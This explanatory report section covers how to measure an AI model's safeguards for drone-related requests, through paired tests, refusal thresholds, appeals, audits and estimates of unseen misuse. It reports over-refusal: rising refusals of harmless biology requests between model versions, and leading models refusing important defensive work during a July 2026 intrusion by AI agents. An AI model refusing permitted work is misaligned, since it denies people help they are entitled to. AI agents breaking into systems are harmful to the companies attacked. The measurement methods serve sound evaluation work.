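Paired requests make small effects easier to detect, since testers can look only at the pairs whose answers differ. Suppose they add the word "target" to 200 harmless requests, and the assistant then refuses 18 that it had accepted and accepts 4 that it had refused. If the word had no effect, changes in both directions would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would happen by chance about 0.4 percent of the time. The word has probably raised false refusals, by about 7 percentage points (a net 14 of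 the 200 requests).

### One threshold moves both error rates

Many safeguards give each request a risk score and refuse it if the score reaches a threshold. These invented figures show what happens when a company moves the threshold without improving the scores:

| Refuse when the risk score is | Harmful compliance | False refusal | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more (everything) | 0% | 100% | 0 |
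| 2 or more | 2% | 40% | 0.58 |
| 5 or more | 10% | 8% | 0.82 |
| 8 or more | 40% | 1% | 0.59 |
| Never | 100% | 0% | 0 |

A lower threshold stops more hostile requests but also refuses more honest ones. The threshold of 5 has the best J, but J treats the two error rates as equally important and ignores how rare hostile requests are. Among 10 million requests with 100 hostile ones, lowering the threshold from 8 to 5 would stop 30 more hostile requests and refuse about 700,000 more honest ones. Refusing roughly 23,000 honest requests to stop each extra hostile one could be worth it for guidance onto moving vehicles, but hardly for spraying routes. Different functions need different thresholds because the harm from each kind of error varies.

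The table also shows how a company can mistake a stricter policy for a better one. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of harmless biology requests rose from 33.3 to 76.6 percent in RefusalBench. Refusals of the riskiest requests were already at 100 percent, so they couldn't rise. To show that a safeguard has improved, a company should compare versions at the same rate of refusing harmless requests and check whether compliance with harmful requests falls.

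### Appeals, audits and incident reports

Tests before release can't anticipate everything people will ask for. Once the policy is in use, appeals are the easiest way to find false refusals. They can reveal within days that a new filter blocks beekeepers or firmware updates. But they are a poor measure of how often false refusals happen, because most people won't bother to appeal, and people who intend misuse can appeal too. If reviewers reverse 60 percent of appealed refusals, that doesn't mean 60 percent of all refusals were wrong.

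Random audits give a better estimate. Suppose an assistant receives 10 million drone requests and refuses 50,000. Reviewers examine 1,000 random refusals and judge 960 of them to be legitimate requests:

estimated false refusals = 96% of 50,000 = 48,000

share of honest requests refused = 48,000 ÷ about 10 million = about 0.5%

A company should publish both the share of its refusals that were wrong and the share of honest requests that it refused. A critic could correctly say that 96 percent of refusals were wrong even if the company wrongly refused only 1 honest request in 200.

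Audits of the requests an assistant granted can miss rare misuse. If reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and find no misuse, the true share is probably below 0.1 percent, but that could still mean up to 10,000 cases in 10 million conversations. Reviewers can find more by sampling heavily from requests for risky functions, such as tracking people combined with load release, and then weighting the results to match ordinary traffic. They still see only what users showed the assistant, and reading private projects intrudes on users' privacy.

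Incident reports from police, aviation authorities and other AI companies provide further evidence, but investigators who recover a drone may not be able to tell which model, if any, wrote its software. Attacks are also too rare to show quickly whether a policy works. Suppose a policy cuts the expected number of attacks in a country from two a year to one. If attacks occur independently, the chance of a year without any rises from about 14 percent to about 37 percent, so one such year would be weak evidence that the policy works.

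### Misuse nobody sees and users who leave

All these measures miss a hostile user whose requests look harmless and whose drone never reaches an investigator. A company can estimate part of what it misses by having testers send hostile projects through ordinary accounts and counting how many its monitors catch, though this covers only the kinds of misuse the testers think of.

Another method comes from counting wild animals. Suppose an automatic monitor finds 20 hostile accounts, outside tips lead to 15, and 5 accounts are on both lists. If the two methods work independently, the estimated total is:

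20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60 accounts

The company knows of 30, so about 30 remain unseen. But careful misusers probably avoid both the monitor and the people who might send a tip, so the real number is likely higher.

A bad policy can appear to improve when the users it refuses leave. Suppose 1,000 people ask for drone code in a month and the assistant refuses 100 of them. If 80 of those 100 stop using the assistant and everyone else returns with similar requests, the next month has 920 users and about 20 refusals. The refusal rate has fallen from 10 percent to about 2 percent without any change in the policy.

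This happens to experts as well as hobbyists. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The leading models refused to help with important defensive work, so the company switched to open-weight models, as Saebo and colleagues report. The developers of the models that refused might have seen only a few blocked requests and then no further requests.

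A company can detect such losses by checking whether users leave more often after a refusal than similar users who got help. For low-risk functions such as route flying, it could also randomly assign users to two versions of the policy and compare how many finish their projects. Surveys through flying clubs, farm organisations and rescue services would reach people who have stopped using the assistant. Misusers who leave won't answer a survey, and the company's figures will improve whether they have given up or are building the same drone with another model.
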